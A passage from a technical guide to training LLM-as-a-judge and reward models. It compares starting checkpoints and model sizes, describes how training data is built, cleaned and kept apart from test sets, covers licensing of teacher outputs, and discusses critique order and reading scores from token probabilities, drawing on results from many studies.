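The later stages lower the score by at most 1.5 points with either dataset alone and raise it by half a point with both. Repeat runs of the same configuration can differ by almost a point, so the later stages may have no effect. The comparison also slightly favors the SFT checkpoint, because the team did most of its hyperparameter tuning on it and the table keeps only the best run.

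So a builder has little reason to avoid a checkpoint just because it has been through DPO or RL. The choice between chat models matters more, at least in the second experiment, where Llama Instruct beats every Tulu checkpoint by at least 3.8 points on the same data. A scalar reward model shouldn't start from the pretrained checkpoint, which ends up eight to ten points behind Instruct across both experiments.

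### Judges built from pretrained checkpoints

A judge that writes text has even more to learn if it starts from a pretrained checkpoint, since it must also follow a rubric and produce a verdict in the right format. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed that about 20,000 examples are enough to teach Qwen2.5-32B-Base to do both.

The team first had GPT-4o compare pairs of answers with known labels, showing it each pair in both orders and having it explain its reasoning step by step. When GPT-4o was right both times, its judgments became SFT data, which the team mixed with some ordinary chat to preserve the judge's general abilities. The team used the pairs that GPT-4o got wrong, or judged differently when the order changed, for DPO. The newly tuned judge wrote six judgments for each of these harder items, and the team matched correct judgments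 with incorrect ones to make 20,000 training pairs.

| Start and training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Instruct, no further training | 87.0 |
| Pretrained, SFT | 87.7 |
| Instruct, DPO | 91.8 |
| Pretrained, SFT then DPO | 92.7 |

With SFT alone, the pretrained model scored just above Qwen's own Instruct version, and DPO added another five points. But Instruct with DPO alone came within a point of the full recipe using half the data, even though the DPO pairs suited it less well because the other model had generated them. The experiment did not include Instruct with both stages, so it shows that a pretrained start can produce a very good judge, but not that it is better than an instruction-tuned start.

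Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, go further and argue that pretrained models already have much of the ability to judge, so that a little training is enough to bring it out. Their task is narrower than ordinary judging. The model answers a prompt and then predicts the scores, from 0 to 9, that GPT-5.4 will give that answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They measure how close the predictions are with

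$$c = \left(1 - \frac{\text{MAE}}{9}\right)^2$$

where MAE is the average gap between the predicted and actual scores. A perfect prediction gives 1. With a few examples in its prompt and no training, Qwen3-4B-Base reached 0.632 on one test set and between 0.50 and 0.70 on three others.

Those figures are less impressive than they look. If the true score is 5, a model that picks digits at random will be off by 2.5 on average, which already gives about 0.52. A model can do much better just by picking common scores more often. The untrained model was worst on very high and very low scores, as one would expect if it mostly picked scores near the middle.

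The results after training are more convincing. The team alternated RL and SFT over 15 rounds. RL rewarded both good answers and accurate predictions, while SFT trained only the score tokens, using GPT-5.4's actual scores. On the first test set, Qwen rose from 0.632 to 0.731, which cuts the typical error from about 1.8 points to 1.3. RL alone, with about 5,000 prompts, reached 0.675. Llama-3-8B-Base started lower, at 0.501, but finished higher, at 0.749.

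The method used only 160 different prompts, but GPT-5.4 supplied far more than 160 labels because it scored new answers to them in every round. The study has one run per condition and no human ratings, and the models graded only their own answers. The results suggest that starting from a pretrained checkpoint takes fewer resources than one might expect, but the study has no instruction-tuned start for comparison. A team with tens of thousands of checked critiques could reasonably include a pretrained checkpoint among its final candidates, but a chat model is the better starting point for other teams.

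### Instruction-tuned or reasoning checkpoints

In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained pairwise judges from instruction-tuned and reasoning models at three sizes. They trained the instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5 Instruct, with SFT on 8,700 worked judgments, then with RL on 64,000 more pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the judgments, and OpenAI's o3 corrected the quarter with the wrong verdict. The reasoning models were Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 examples from its own reasoning model, R1. These could already reason at length, so the team skipped SFT and used only RL.

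| Size and start | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B instruction-tuned | 85.2 | 70.2 | 66.4 | 73.9 |
| 7B reasoning | 80.1 | 72.4 | 55.1 | 69.2 |
| 14B instruction-tuned | 88.2 | 76.1 | 69.2 | 77.8 |
| 14B reasoning | 88.9 | 81.5 | 68.5 | 79.6 |
| 32B instruction-tuned | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |
| 32B reasoning | 90.9 | 83.9 | 69.8 | 81.5 |

The better starting checkpoint depends on the benchmark, which the averages don't show. On RM-Bench, which tests whether an evaluator notices subtle errors, judges trained from reasoning checkpoints do better at every size. More than half of the benchmark's items are maths or code, and on the maths items the 32B judge trained from a reasoning checkpoint got 91.8% right, against 73% for the best earlier evaluator. Judges trained from instruction-tuned checkpoints do better at every size on RMB, which covers helpfulness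 and harmlessness in 49 everyday situations.

The 11-point loss on RMB at 7B probably exaggerates the problem. DeepSeek built its 7B model from Qwen2.5-Math, a maths specialist, but used general Qwen2.5 models for the two larger ones. The two starting checkpoints being compared also had different prompts and training before RL, so the difference in scores can't be attributed to the choice of checkpoint alone.

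Cost may decide the choice of checkpoint for some teams. Starting from an instruction-tuned model requires worked judgments from a stronger model, although perhaps not many. In a separate test on the 32B Instruct model, Chen and colleagues skipped SFT, and RewardBench accuracy dropped only from 91.4 to 90.8. At 14B, however, RL without SFT became unstable near the end of training. Starting from a reasoning model doesn't require these worked judgments, but the resulting judges tend to write more, which makes every verdict more expensive. That expense is worthwhile for grading maths and code, but the instruction-tuned checkpoint is the safer choice for ordinary chat.

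### A checkpoint that already knows the language

The multilingual families in the last section, EuroLLM and Aya, didn't beat Qwen as judges, but extra language training can still be a good reason to choose one checkpoint over another within a family. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri, 2026) tested this with pointwise judges for English, Spanish and Basque. The judges started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, DeepSeek's reasoning version of Llama 8B, and Latxa, a Llama 3.1 model with further training in Basque. The main results mostly average the three or compare Latxa with Llama Instruct, so they add little evidence about reasoning checkpoints.

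The team machine-translated an English set of 100,000 graded responses to use as training data. The test set, RECON, has 500 responses that GPT-4o wrote, each to fit a target score from 1 to 5. A high correlation on RECON therefore means agreement with those target scores, which may differ from the scores a person would give.

A team that needs a Basque judge can translate the training data or find a model that already handles Basque well. Latxa trained on English data reached a correlation of 0.760 on the Basque test, while Llama Instruct trained on Basque data reached 0.717. After training on all three languages, Latxa reached 0.805 and Llama Instruct 0.732. Latxa was also well ahead in English, at 0.836 against 0.741, so its ability in Basque probably doesn't fully explain its lead. Still, for a language that the main model handles badly, a checkpoint like Latxa is easy to try and saves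 translating 100,000 items.

### How much a larger model helps

The longest series of model sizes comes from *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, which introduced Scientific Judge, a family of pairwise judges all trained with RL using citation counts as labels. Each judge reads the titles and abstracts of two papers from the same field and period and predicts which one has more citations. The table shows consistent accuracy, where chance is 25%.

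| Base model (Instruct) | Untuned | Trained on all fields | Trained on computer science only | Trained on all fields, tested on 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5.3 | 61.9 | 55.2 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 28.0 | 72.8 | 68.2 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.2 | 76.6 | 72.2 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 58.2 | 79.9 | 79.6 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 63.5 | 81.5 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 58.1 | 77.3 | 68.9 | 80.9 |
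| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 69.7 | 82.7 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.3 | 57.9 | 55.5 | 58.7 |

Training closes most of the gap between sizes, cutting the 32B Qwen2.5 model's lead over the 7B from 13 points to five. Going from 1.5B to 3B adds 11 points, but going from 14B to 32B adds just 1.6, which could be chance on a test of 1,000 pairs. The trained 32B judge scores about the same as GPT-5.4, which got 81.6 without tuning.

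The third column of scores is better evidence for choosing a larger model. These judges were trained only on computer science papers but were tested on the same set, which also covers maths, physics and other fields. The 14B and 32B models lost essentially nothing, while the 3B and 7B models lost more than four points. Larger Qwen2.5 models seem to learn something more general from the same examples. Total size doesn't guarantee this, since Qwen3 30B-A3B, which uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, lost six points.

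A newer model can outperform a larger one. On papers from 2025, the 4B Qwen3 judge beat the 32B Qwen2.5 judge by seven points. Part of that lead may be because Qwen3 came out later and its data included more recent research, although its gains from training held up on papers published after its release. Model family matters too: Llama 3.1 8B scored 57.9, below a Qwen model a fifth of its size. A builder should choose a family and generation before deciding whether to use a larger model.

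Other experiments differ on how quickly the benefit runs out. In the RM-R1 table, the instruction-tuned judges gain about four points from 7B to 14B and three more from 14B to 32B, so there is little sign of a plateau. Chen and colleagues also conclude that larger models gain more from training, but they base this on only three sizes. Scientific Judge found the opposite, with the smallest model gaining 57 points and the 32B gaining 18. Most of that difference is because the small model started at only 5.3%, when it was usually choosing by position.

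For scalar reward models, a good recipe can matter more than size. Malik and colleagues got 76.1 on RewardBench 2 from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and 72.8 from the 8B version, a difference of only 3.3 points despite almost nine times the parameters. The best model on their leaderboard, the 8B Skywork-Reward-V2, scored 84.1. The 3B model in the same series scored 74.7, so size still helped within that recipe.

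### When training makes a large model worse

A large model also starts with more ability that fine-tuning can damage. Zubiaga and colleagues tuned Latxa at 8B and 70B and tested both on FLASK, a set of 2,000 responses scored by people. The responses are quite different from the training data, whose scores don't come from people. The table shows correlations with the human scores.

| Latxa | English | Spanish | Basque |
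|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untuned | 0.301 | 0.193 | 0.213 |
| 8B, tuned | 0.393 | 0.258 | 0.308 |
| 70B, untuned | 0.594 | 0.476 | 0.424 |
| 70B, tuned | 0.440 | 0.350 | 0.336 |

Training helped the small model and hurt the large one in every language. With each pass over the data, the 70B judge gave more responses the top score of 5. Its agreement fell most on qualities such as logical correctness and factuality, but improved slightly on conciseness and readability. The 70B model probably got worse because it could already grade reasonably well, and training replaced its scoring patterns with those in the training set. The 14B M-Prometheus judge's performance on RewardBench declined in a similar way.

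Zubiaga and colleagues conclude that a tuned 8B judge is nearly as good as a tuned 70B one on RECON, which resembles the training data. One of their tables supports this: the two Latxa judges score within 0.023 of each other in all three languages. But in another table, for what seem to be the same judges, the 70B leads by 0.06 to 0.13. The FLASK result is more useful because it uses human scores and its direction is the same in all three languages. Without training data close to the real task, a large untuned model is a better choice than a tuned model of either size.

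### What the extra accuracy costs

The computing needed to process each token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters the model uses for it. Larger models also take more computing to train. Chen and colleagues used one server with eight H100 processors to train their 7B judges, two such servers for 14B and four for 32B.

At the speed that Zhu and colleagues reported for the 7B JudgeLM, judging a million pairs in both orders takes roughly 160 GPU-hours, or $320 at $2 per GPU-hour. A 32B judge needs about 4.6 times the computing, which brings the cost to roughly $1,460. If the accuracy gap is the same as in Scientific Judge, the larger judge gets 49,000 more pairs right, at an added cost of just over two cents for each. Judges that write long explanations cost several times more at either size. A 7B judge that writes 2,000 tokens needs about as much computing to generate its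 output as a 32B judge that writes 440.

Two cents per corrected verdict is cheap compared with three minutes of a person's time, and the price of a 32B judge hardly matters for an evaluation that runs once a month. Size matters more when the judge supplies rewards during reinforcement learning, because it shares hardware with the model being trained and a slow judge delays every step. A model like Qwen3 30B-A3B is a good choice here for a team with enough memory. It scored highest in the Scientific Judge comparison while using less compute per token than a 7B model.

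A judge of 4 to 8 billion parameters is enough when the task is stable, the training data closely resembles it, and there are many outputs to grade. A judge of 14 billion or more is easiest to justify when it will meet subjects missing from its training data or check difficult reasoning. To choose between them, the builder can train a small and a medium model on the same pilot data and test both on two sets of items, one like the training data and one from a subject left out of it. The small model is enough if the larger one is ahead only on the familiar items, and by no more than a couple of points.

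## Building the training data

Each training example pairs an input, which is everything the judge will read, with the output it should learn to write. Builders can write examples from scratch, reuse public datasets, or both.

### One complete example

*Atla Selene Mini* (2025), the report on an 8-billion-parameter judge from the start-up Atla, includes a full example for pointwise judging, paraphrased in the table.

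| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | A novelist wants a funny author's note for a comic mystery, with the reasons for writing it, the inspirations and an anecdote |
| Response | A few flat sentences that mention reasons, inspirations and an anecdote but don't give any |
| Rubric | Does the response use humour effectively? 1 means no humour, 3 means some humour that could fit in better, 5 means humour that fits perfectly |
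| Reference answer (optional) | A full, jokey note that would earn a 5 |
| Critique | The note is bland, with no humour and no anecdote. Funny experiences and a more conversational tone would help |
| Verdict | 1 |

The prompt also gives general rules and the output format. A pairwise example has a second response, and the verdict is A or B. DPO also needs a bad output for the same input, which here is a critique praising the note for doing "a great job" with humour, followed by a score of 3.

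The example comes from the training data of the open judge Prometheus. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) retrained their 7B judge without some of these parts. On 80 general chat questions, the correlation between its scores and GPT-4's fell from 0.457 to 0.355 without the rubric and to 0.349 without the reference answer. With a reference answer, the judge doesn't have to solve the task itself.

Reference answers help less when a question has many good answers. *Training an LLM-as-a-Judge Model* (Hu, Xia et al., 2025) tested this with Themis, a judge built at Alibaba Cloud. It measured agreement with human scores, giving full credit for an exact match and a quarter credit for a score one point off. On real user questions, human-corrected reference answers raised agreement by 0.09 on closed tasks such as maths, but by less than 0.01 on open ones. Using GPT-4's uncorrected answers as references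 lowered agreement on role-play by 0.06. Builders should therefore include references for maths and factual questions, but can leave them out for creative work.

### Where the gold labels come from

Human labels are noisy. If each grader independently departs from the majority view with probability $e$, two graders agree with probability

$$1 - 2e(1-e)$$

and the 81% agreement between human graders in the study by Zheng and colleagues implies that $e$ is about 0.11. By that estimate, roughly one vote in nine is wrong. Random errors like these partly cancel out in a large dataset, but tastes that most graders share, such as a liking for long answers, do not.

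Expert labels are also expensive. *Eye of Judgement* (2025) describes POLLUX, a Russian-language benchmark with scores from expert panels, and two judges trained to imitate those experts. The team considered having experts label the training data too, but using the same panels risked leaking test information into training, and hiring new ones would have doubled the project's cost. They used synthetic data instead.

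A teacher model is cheaper, but it tends to repeat its mistakes, and a judge trained on its verdicts learns them. The judge may also favour responses from models related to the teacher, a bias called preference leakage. Many builders reduce wrong verdicts by giving the teacher a gold label from elsewhere and asking only for a critique that supports it. If that label is wrong, the teacher argues persuasively for the wrong answer. It is safer to keep only the critiques in which the teacher reached the right verdict by itself, as Yu and colleagues did for SFT, but this leaves out the hardest items.

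Questions with checkable answers make it possible to label responses without relying on taste. Singh and colleagues sampled 20 responses per question from each of nine models, checked the final answers, and paired a right response with a wrong one from the same model. Using a single model for each pair makes it harder for a judge to choose by writing style. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that read images as well as text. When choosing between two short solutions, the untuned Qwen3-VL 8B picked the correct one 81% of the time if they came from different models, but only 58% if they came from the same model.

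A response can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Chen and colleagues planted errors in the steps of correct solutions and asked judges to pick the original. Qwen2.5-VL 7B did so 41–58% of the time, depending on the type of error, which is close to guessing. A label based only on the final answer marks both versions as correct, so it can't teach a judge to tell them apart. Checkable labels also cover only questions with a definite answer, which excludes most writing and advice.

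### The Feedback Collection

A teacher model can produce most of a judge's training data with almost no human labelling, as it did for Prometheus's Feedback Collection. The researchers wrote 50 rubrics by hand. They showed GPT-4 four of these at a time and asked it for new ones, which it also paraphrased, until they had 1,000. GPT-4 then wrote 20 instructions to suit each rubric, for a total of 20,000.

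For each instruction, GPT-4 wrote five responses, one for each score from 1 to 5, and a critique of each. This produced 100,000 examples, 20,000 at each score. GPT-4 also wrote a second response worth a 5 to serve as the reference answer. The researchers kept responses at about 200 tokens for every score so that the judge wouldn't learn to reward length.

In this method, GPT-4 writes each response to match a target score, and that score becomes the label without anyone checking that the response deserves it. When GPT-4 graded a test set made the same way, its scores had a correlation of only 0.74 with the intended ones. The 13B Prometheus judge's scores had a correlation of 0.86.

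Part of that advantage probably comes from learning how GPT-4 writes when it aims for a particular score. The novelist's note above is an example, since few real models would fail by announcing an anecdote and not telling it. On real chatbots' answers to the 80 chat questions, the 13B judge's correlation with GPT-4's scores was only 0.466. Kim and colleagues suggest that the correlation also dropped because their training instructions are much longer and more detailed than those questions. Prometheus matched human scores about as well as GPT-4 did (0.897 against 0.882), but on just 45 items.

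The follow-up dataset took much less effort. *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk et al., 2024) paired up the five responses to each instruction, giving ten pairs per instruction and 200,000 in total. The existing scores determined the winner of each pair, and GPT-4 wrote a new critique comparing the two responses. Any error in the original scores carries over to the pairs.

### Reusing public datasets

Selene Mini's training data started as 577,000 examples from 16 public datasets that already had labels. It excluded older datasets because weaker models had written much of their content. Some of the 16 datasets had pairwise labels, and others had scores or yes-or-no labels.

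Each item's existing label served as the right verdict. The wrong verdict was the other response for a pair, or a score at least two points away for an item scored out of five. A model then wrote a critique arguing for each verdict, which gave a good and a bad output for DPO. About 70% of the examples include critiques, and the rest have only verdicts.

The team also used a scalar reward model to remove low-quality items from four of the largest datasets. To test this filter, they compared training on filtered items with training on the same number of randomly chosen items. Filtering helped a lot with some datasets and very little with others, so it is worth testing on each dataset separately. They ran a similar trial to decide whether to include each dataset at all.

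The finished judge scored 89.1 on RewardBench, against 75.0 for the untuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Its agreement with medical experts rose from 64% to 74%, and its agreement on a financial dataset rose from 66% to 72%. Its score for comparing long answers fell from 73.0 to 68.8, so even a carefully filtered training mix can damage a skill the base model had.

*CompassJudger-1* (Cao, Lam et al., 2024) drew on a larger pool of about two million items from 18 datasets. The team used Qwen2.5-72B to redo old labels from weaker models such as ChatGPT, and balanced the number of examples per topic. Most of the pool was "reward data", preference pairs that originally had no critiques. The team added critiques to some of these pairs and tested what share of the final mix should be reward data. The table shows the results for the 7B judge. JudgerBench, the team's own test set, measures how well a judge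 agrees with human votes and whether it can follow the varied instructions of other benchmarks.

| Share of reward data | RewardBench | JudgerBench |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 81.0 | 63.3 |
| 33% | 81.2 | 64.6 |
| 50% | 82.3 | 66.5 |
| 66% | 83.1 | 69.7 |
| 75% | 83.3 | 61.2 |
| 83% | 83.4 | 43.8 |

The worst mix of training data scored highest on RewardBench. It had too much reward data, so the judge began to give verdicts without explanations and could no longer handle tasks that called for a critique. The final 900,000 examples combined critiques, reward data and general instruction data (ordinary requests with good answers) in a 1:3:1 ratio.

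The general data is meant to stop the judge from forgetting how to follow instructions. It raised the model's average score on four tests of its own answers from 49.0 to 52.8. Its average score as a judge only rose from 69.3 to 69.7, too small a change to support the paper's claim that general data improves judging. Including some is still sensible if users will write their own prompts.

### Generating questions for each kind of task

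Public datasets contain many questions of some kinds and few of others, so the Themis team generated its own data. The team worked with GPT-4 to choose ten scenarios, such as translation, creative writing and programming, and to write 81 criteria across them. A small separate model assigns each incoming question to a scenario, and Themis receives a prompt with that scenario's criteria. The small model chose the right scenario for 93% of 683 real questions.

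For seven scenarios, a question-writing model read a Wikipedia passage and wrote a request of the required type. This worked badly for maths, programming and reading comprehension, where a random passage rarely suits the task. For those, the team asked a model to act as a test writer and specified the subject, topic, difficulty and audience. The two methods together produced about 22,000 questions. Five models of varying ability answered them, and GPT-4 graded a sample of the answers to provide 15,000 training examples.

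The table compares the average gap between each judge's scores and human scores, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Judge | Generated questions | Real user questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B, untuned | 1.035 | 1.320 |
| Themis 14B | 0.673 | 0.756 |
| GPT-4, the teacher | 0.664 | 0.685 |

Themis almost matched its teacher on questions from its own generator but was further behind on real users' questions. A team with logs of real user questions should start with those and generate questions only for the types the logs lack.

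### Cleaning and balancing

Critiques and verdicts don't always match. In Selene Mini's data, they disagreed in 23.7% of the deliberately wrong outputs and 0.8% of the right ones. Even 0.8% would be several thousand examples in that dataset. In the bad output for the novelist's note, for example, "a great job" hardly fits a score of 3. The team used a prompted model to find and remove the inconsistent outputs among the right ones, and the finished judge's critiques and verdicts disagreed in only about 0.1% of 3,000 test judgments. This check can't catch a critique that agrees with a wrong verdict, so someone should also read a sample by hand.

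A lopsided spread of scores is easier to spot. An early version of Themis gave far too many 4s because 56% of its training scores were 4s. After the team removed some of the examples scored 4, the judge's average error fell from 1.068 to 0.908, close to GPT-4's 0.868. Balancing can discard a lot of data, though. Kim and colleagues kept only 30,000 of the 67,500 examples in the FLASK dataset because most of the 67,500 had the top score. The test set should keep the natural spread, since it reflects what the judge will score in use.

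In pairwise data, the right answer also needs to be split evenly between the two positions. Kim and colleagues made A and B the right answer 100,000 times each. Themis's training data includes each pair in both orders, which turned 3,803 comparisons into 7,606 examples.

A judge trained on only one prompt may fail on others. When Hu and colleagues gave Themis's prompts to Auto-J, an older open judge, it produced no valid results. To avoid this with Themis, they had a model reword the 81 criteria into more than 2,400 variants. They also made examples with only some of the criteria and converted scores to other scales, such as 1–3 and 1–10. Average error fell slightly, from 0.699 to 0.684 on one test set and from 0.703 to 0.676 on the other. The main benefit is that users can supply their own criteria and scales.

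### Keeping the test separate

Training sets and test sets often draw on the same sources. VL-RewardBench, a test for judges that read images, includes items from two public datasets that Chen and colleagues also used for training. After they removed the shared questions, the two datasets still supplied 31,000 of their 142,000 pairs. Searching for overlapping questions is better than searching for overlapping examples, because the same question may appear with different responses. Exact matching misses reworded questions, so a search for close matches is also worth adding.

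When a builder sets aside part of the data as a test set, all the responses to an instruction should go on the same side of the split. The Feedback Collection, for example, has five responses to every instruction. If a builder splits such data at random, most test instructions will also appear in training with other responses, and the judge can do well by remembering what a good answer to each instruction looks like.

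Singh and colleagues made two test sets, one with new responses to training questions and the other with entirely new questions. All their judges did worse on the new questions. The POLLUX team held out whole types of task, including style transfer and code modification, which is a better test for a general-purpose judge. Testing on new rubrics alone is not enough. Prometheus scored almost the same on familiar and unfamiliar rubrics (0.861 and 0.860), but GPT-4 had written the responses in both sets by the same method used for the training data.

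### How much data is enough

Judges trained on very different amounts of data show no clear relation between quantity and improvement. The table shows RewardBench accuracy before and after training.

| Judge | Examples | Base model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, DPO only | 20,000 | Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 87.0 | 91.8 |
| Selene Mini | 577,000 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 75.0 | 89.1 |
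| CompassJudger-1 7B | 900,000 | Qwen2.5 7B | 78.9 | 83.1 |

The base models and training methods differ too much to credit any of these gains to the amount of data. FARE, a later family of judges, used about 2.5 million examples, but it differs in other ways too. Experiments that change only the data are more useful.

Hu and colleagues found that adding randomly chosen examples to Themis's training set stopped helping after 800. Trained on 800 examples in the best mix of scenarios, the model scored 0.396 on the team's combined measure, compared with 0.401 when trained on all 14,010. The mix mattered far more than the amount. A different mix of 800 examples cut the score from about 0.4 to 0.2.

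Choosing better examples helped a little. For each example, the team calculated

$$\text{IFD} = \frac{L(A \mid Q)}{L(A)}$$

where $L(A \mid Q)$ is the model's error in predicting the target output $A$ when it has read the prompt $Q$, and $L(A)$ is its error without the prompt. A high value means that the prompt does little to help the model predict the output, which usually marks an item that is hard to judge. The team dropped the most extreme values, which are often faulty items, and favoured high values among the rest. The best 3,200 examples scored 0.410. That is barely above the full set, but it took less than a quarter of the data.

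In the JudgeProfile experiments, by contrast, increasing the number of labels from about 4,400 to 37,500 raised accuracy by four to seven points. One likely reason is that those labels came from many sources. Every Themis label came from GPT-4, and more examples from one teacher repeat that teacher's errors. The JudgeProfile test pairs also came from the same datasets as the training pairs, which favours larger training sets.

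Training on data close to the task can work better than training on a larger general dataset. Kim and colleagues trained a 13B judge on the 30,000 FLASK examples, which use only 12 rubrics. On FLASK's test questions, its correlation with GPT-4 was 0.517, compared with 0.467 for Prometheus, which was trained on 100,000 examples. On unfamiliar custom rubrics, its correlation was only 0.454, compared with 0.860 for Prometheus.

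Chen and colleagues conclude that extra public preference pairs now add little because base models have improved so much. They trained six models on the same 142,000 pairs. The table shows accuracy on three tests before and after training, and the last test is their own.

| Base model | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | M-JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 39.9 → 72.6 | 57.0 → 62.3 | 45.7 → 44.1 |
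| InternVL3.5 8B | 51.1 → 75.6 | 63.3 → 66.1 | 47.3 → 51.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 55.3 → 70.1 | 56.2 → 59.9 | 46.0 → 48.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 61.8 → 75.9 | 63.0 → 64.8 | 50.0 → 50.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 63.9 → 77.2 | 65.7 → 65.4 | 50.8 → 53.5 |
| UnifiedReward 7B, already a judge | 75.9 → 81.6 | 62.3 → 63.5 | 48.0 → 51.2 |

The results support this only in part. On Multimodal RewardBench, the gain shrinks from almost four points for the smallest Qwen model to nothing for the largest. But on VL-RewardBench the largest still gains 13 points, and on M-JudgeBench better models don't gain less. Every model was also trained on the same 142,000 pairs, so the experiment can't show the effect of using more. The most relevant result is for UnifiedReward, which already had preference training and gained the least on VL-RewardBench.

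The same study made better use of a small amount of new data by generating short and long solutions to problems with known answers, then pairing right solutions with wrong ones of similar and different lengths. Adding 13,000 of these pairs raised M-JudgeBench scores by another 4 to 12 points. Most scores on the two older tests barely changed, and M-JudgeBench contains the same kinds of pair, so this is mainly evidence that targeted data fixes the specific weakness it was built to address.

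A sensible first dataset is a few thousand varied, carefully checked examples from the actual task. The builder can train on a quarter of them, then half, then all, and test each judge on the same held-out questions. If the last doubling improves results by more than repeat runs differ, more examples are worth collecting. Otherwise, a new source of labels or a missing type of question will probably help more than similar examples.

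### Permission to use a teacher's outputs

JudgeLM, Prometheus and Themis all learned from GPT-4, but training on another model's outputs may be legally restricted. In 2025, the terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all barred customers from using their services to develop competing models. Whether a specialised judge competes with a general chatbot is debatable. OpenAI's business terms made an exception for models that mainly classify or organise data, provided the customer didn't share them with others. This exception fits a private judge that outputs only a verdict fairly well, but not a public judge that writes critiques.

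Licensing is usually simpler with open-weight teachers. The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences place no special limits on training with a model's outputs. Some companies' own licences add conditions. Llama 3.1's licence requires anyone who distributes a model trained on its outputs to begin that model's name with "Llama", and the licence for Qwen2.5-72B, CompassJudger-1's teacher, requires a visible credit to Qwen. These terms change, so the builder should read the version in force when the teacher generates the data and record which model wrote each example. Public datasets need the same check, because a dataset's own licence doesn't remove restrictions the builder has separately accepted from the teacher's provider.

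## What the judge should write

A judge can output a single letter or several paragraphs. The builder has to choose the format before making the training data, because the judge learns to copy the format of its examples.

| Output | Example | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | B | Fast and cheap | No explanation to read when the verdict looks wrong |
| Score only | 4 | One call per response | Many ties on short scales |
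| Critique, then verdict | Response A drops a minus sign, so B | The verdict can use the critique | Slower and more expensive |
| Verdict, then critique | B, because response A drops a minus sign | The judge can stop after the verdict | The critique can't change the verdict |
| Ranking | C, A, B | One call for many responses | Probably needs a strong model |

### Critique first or verdict first

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends only on the text before it. If $x$ is the prompt, $C$ the critique and $V$ the verdict, a judge that writes the critique first produces them with probability

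$$P(C \mid x)\,P(V \mid x, C)$$

and a judge that writes the verdict first produces them with probability

$$P(V \mid x)\,P(C \mid x, V)$$

If the judge writes its verdict before its reasoning, the verdict depends on the prompt alone. When the judge has to work through a sum to find an error, it will find the error only after it has chosen a winner.

A critique written after the verdict is also less informative. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, point out that it reflects only the verdict the judge chose. A judge that gave A a probability of 51% will still argue for A, and the reader won't learn that the judge was almost evenly split.

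JudgeLM puts the verdict first because this saves time. A judge can also reason at length, give its verdict and then add a short explanation for the user, but this takes the most compute.

### Reading a score from token probabilities

Before a model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Suppose a judge gives the scores 1 to 5 probabilities of 0.02, 0.08, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.25. The most likely score is 4. The expected score weights each score by its probability:

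$$1(0.02) + 2(0.08) + 3(0.20) + 4(0.45) + 5(0.25) = 3.83$$

If another response gets 0, 0.01, 0.09, 0.50 and 0.40, its most likely score is also 4, but its expected score is 4.29. The expected score can therefore separate two responses that would otherwise tie, which helps when a judge ranks responses or supplies rewards. *TrustJudge* (2025) argues more generally that taking the most likely score discards the rest of the distribution.

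Wang and colleagues compared the two methods using GPT-4o, two small open models and Prometheus 2 7B. The expected score was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. On a scale of 1 to 9, the most likely scores tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama 3.1 8B. On those pairs, the expected score picked the better response about 70% of the time. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) also found that using the whole distribution usually worked better, but that the best range of scores varied with the judge and the dataset.

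The same method works for a yes-or-no verdict. At the point where the verdict goes, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that spell "yes" and, separately, of all those that spell "no". If the two totals are $Y$ and $N$, then

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{Y}{Y + N}$$ "Yes", "yes" and "yes" with a leading space can all be separate tokens, and leaving one out distorts the result. A commercial API may return only the 20 most likely tokens, so an unlikely verdict can be missing altogether. Scores above 9 can cause trouble too, because some models split "10" into two tokens, and the probability of "1" then covers both 1 and 10.

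Even correctly extracted probabilities can mislead. If a judge puts half its probability on 1 and half on 5, the expected score is 3, which the judge gave no probability. Writing a critique first also narrows the distribution. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Llama's scores on RewardBench had an average standard deviation of 10% of the scale without a critique and 6% with one. After a critique, the probabilities mostly show how well each score fits that critique, and another critique of the same response might have led to a different score. Sampling several critiques and averaging their scores should recover some of the lost spread, but it takes several times as much compute.

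### Whether written reasoning helps

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested three small Qwen3 models as pairwise judges on RewardBench, without fine-tuning them. Qwen3 has a thinking mode, in which it writes a chain of reasoning before it answers. Each pair of figures shows accuracy without thinking, then with it, and the last column shows how much more computation the thinking mode used.

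| Model | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 64.0 → 83.0 | 44.5 → 46.6 | 47.8 → 48.1 | 51.5 → 70.3 | 2.2× |
| 1.7B | 86.5 → 93.0 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 65.8 → 86.9 | 1.8× |
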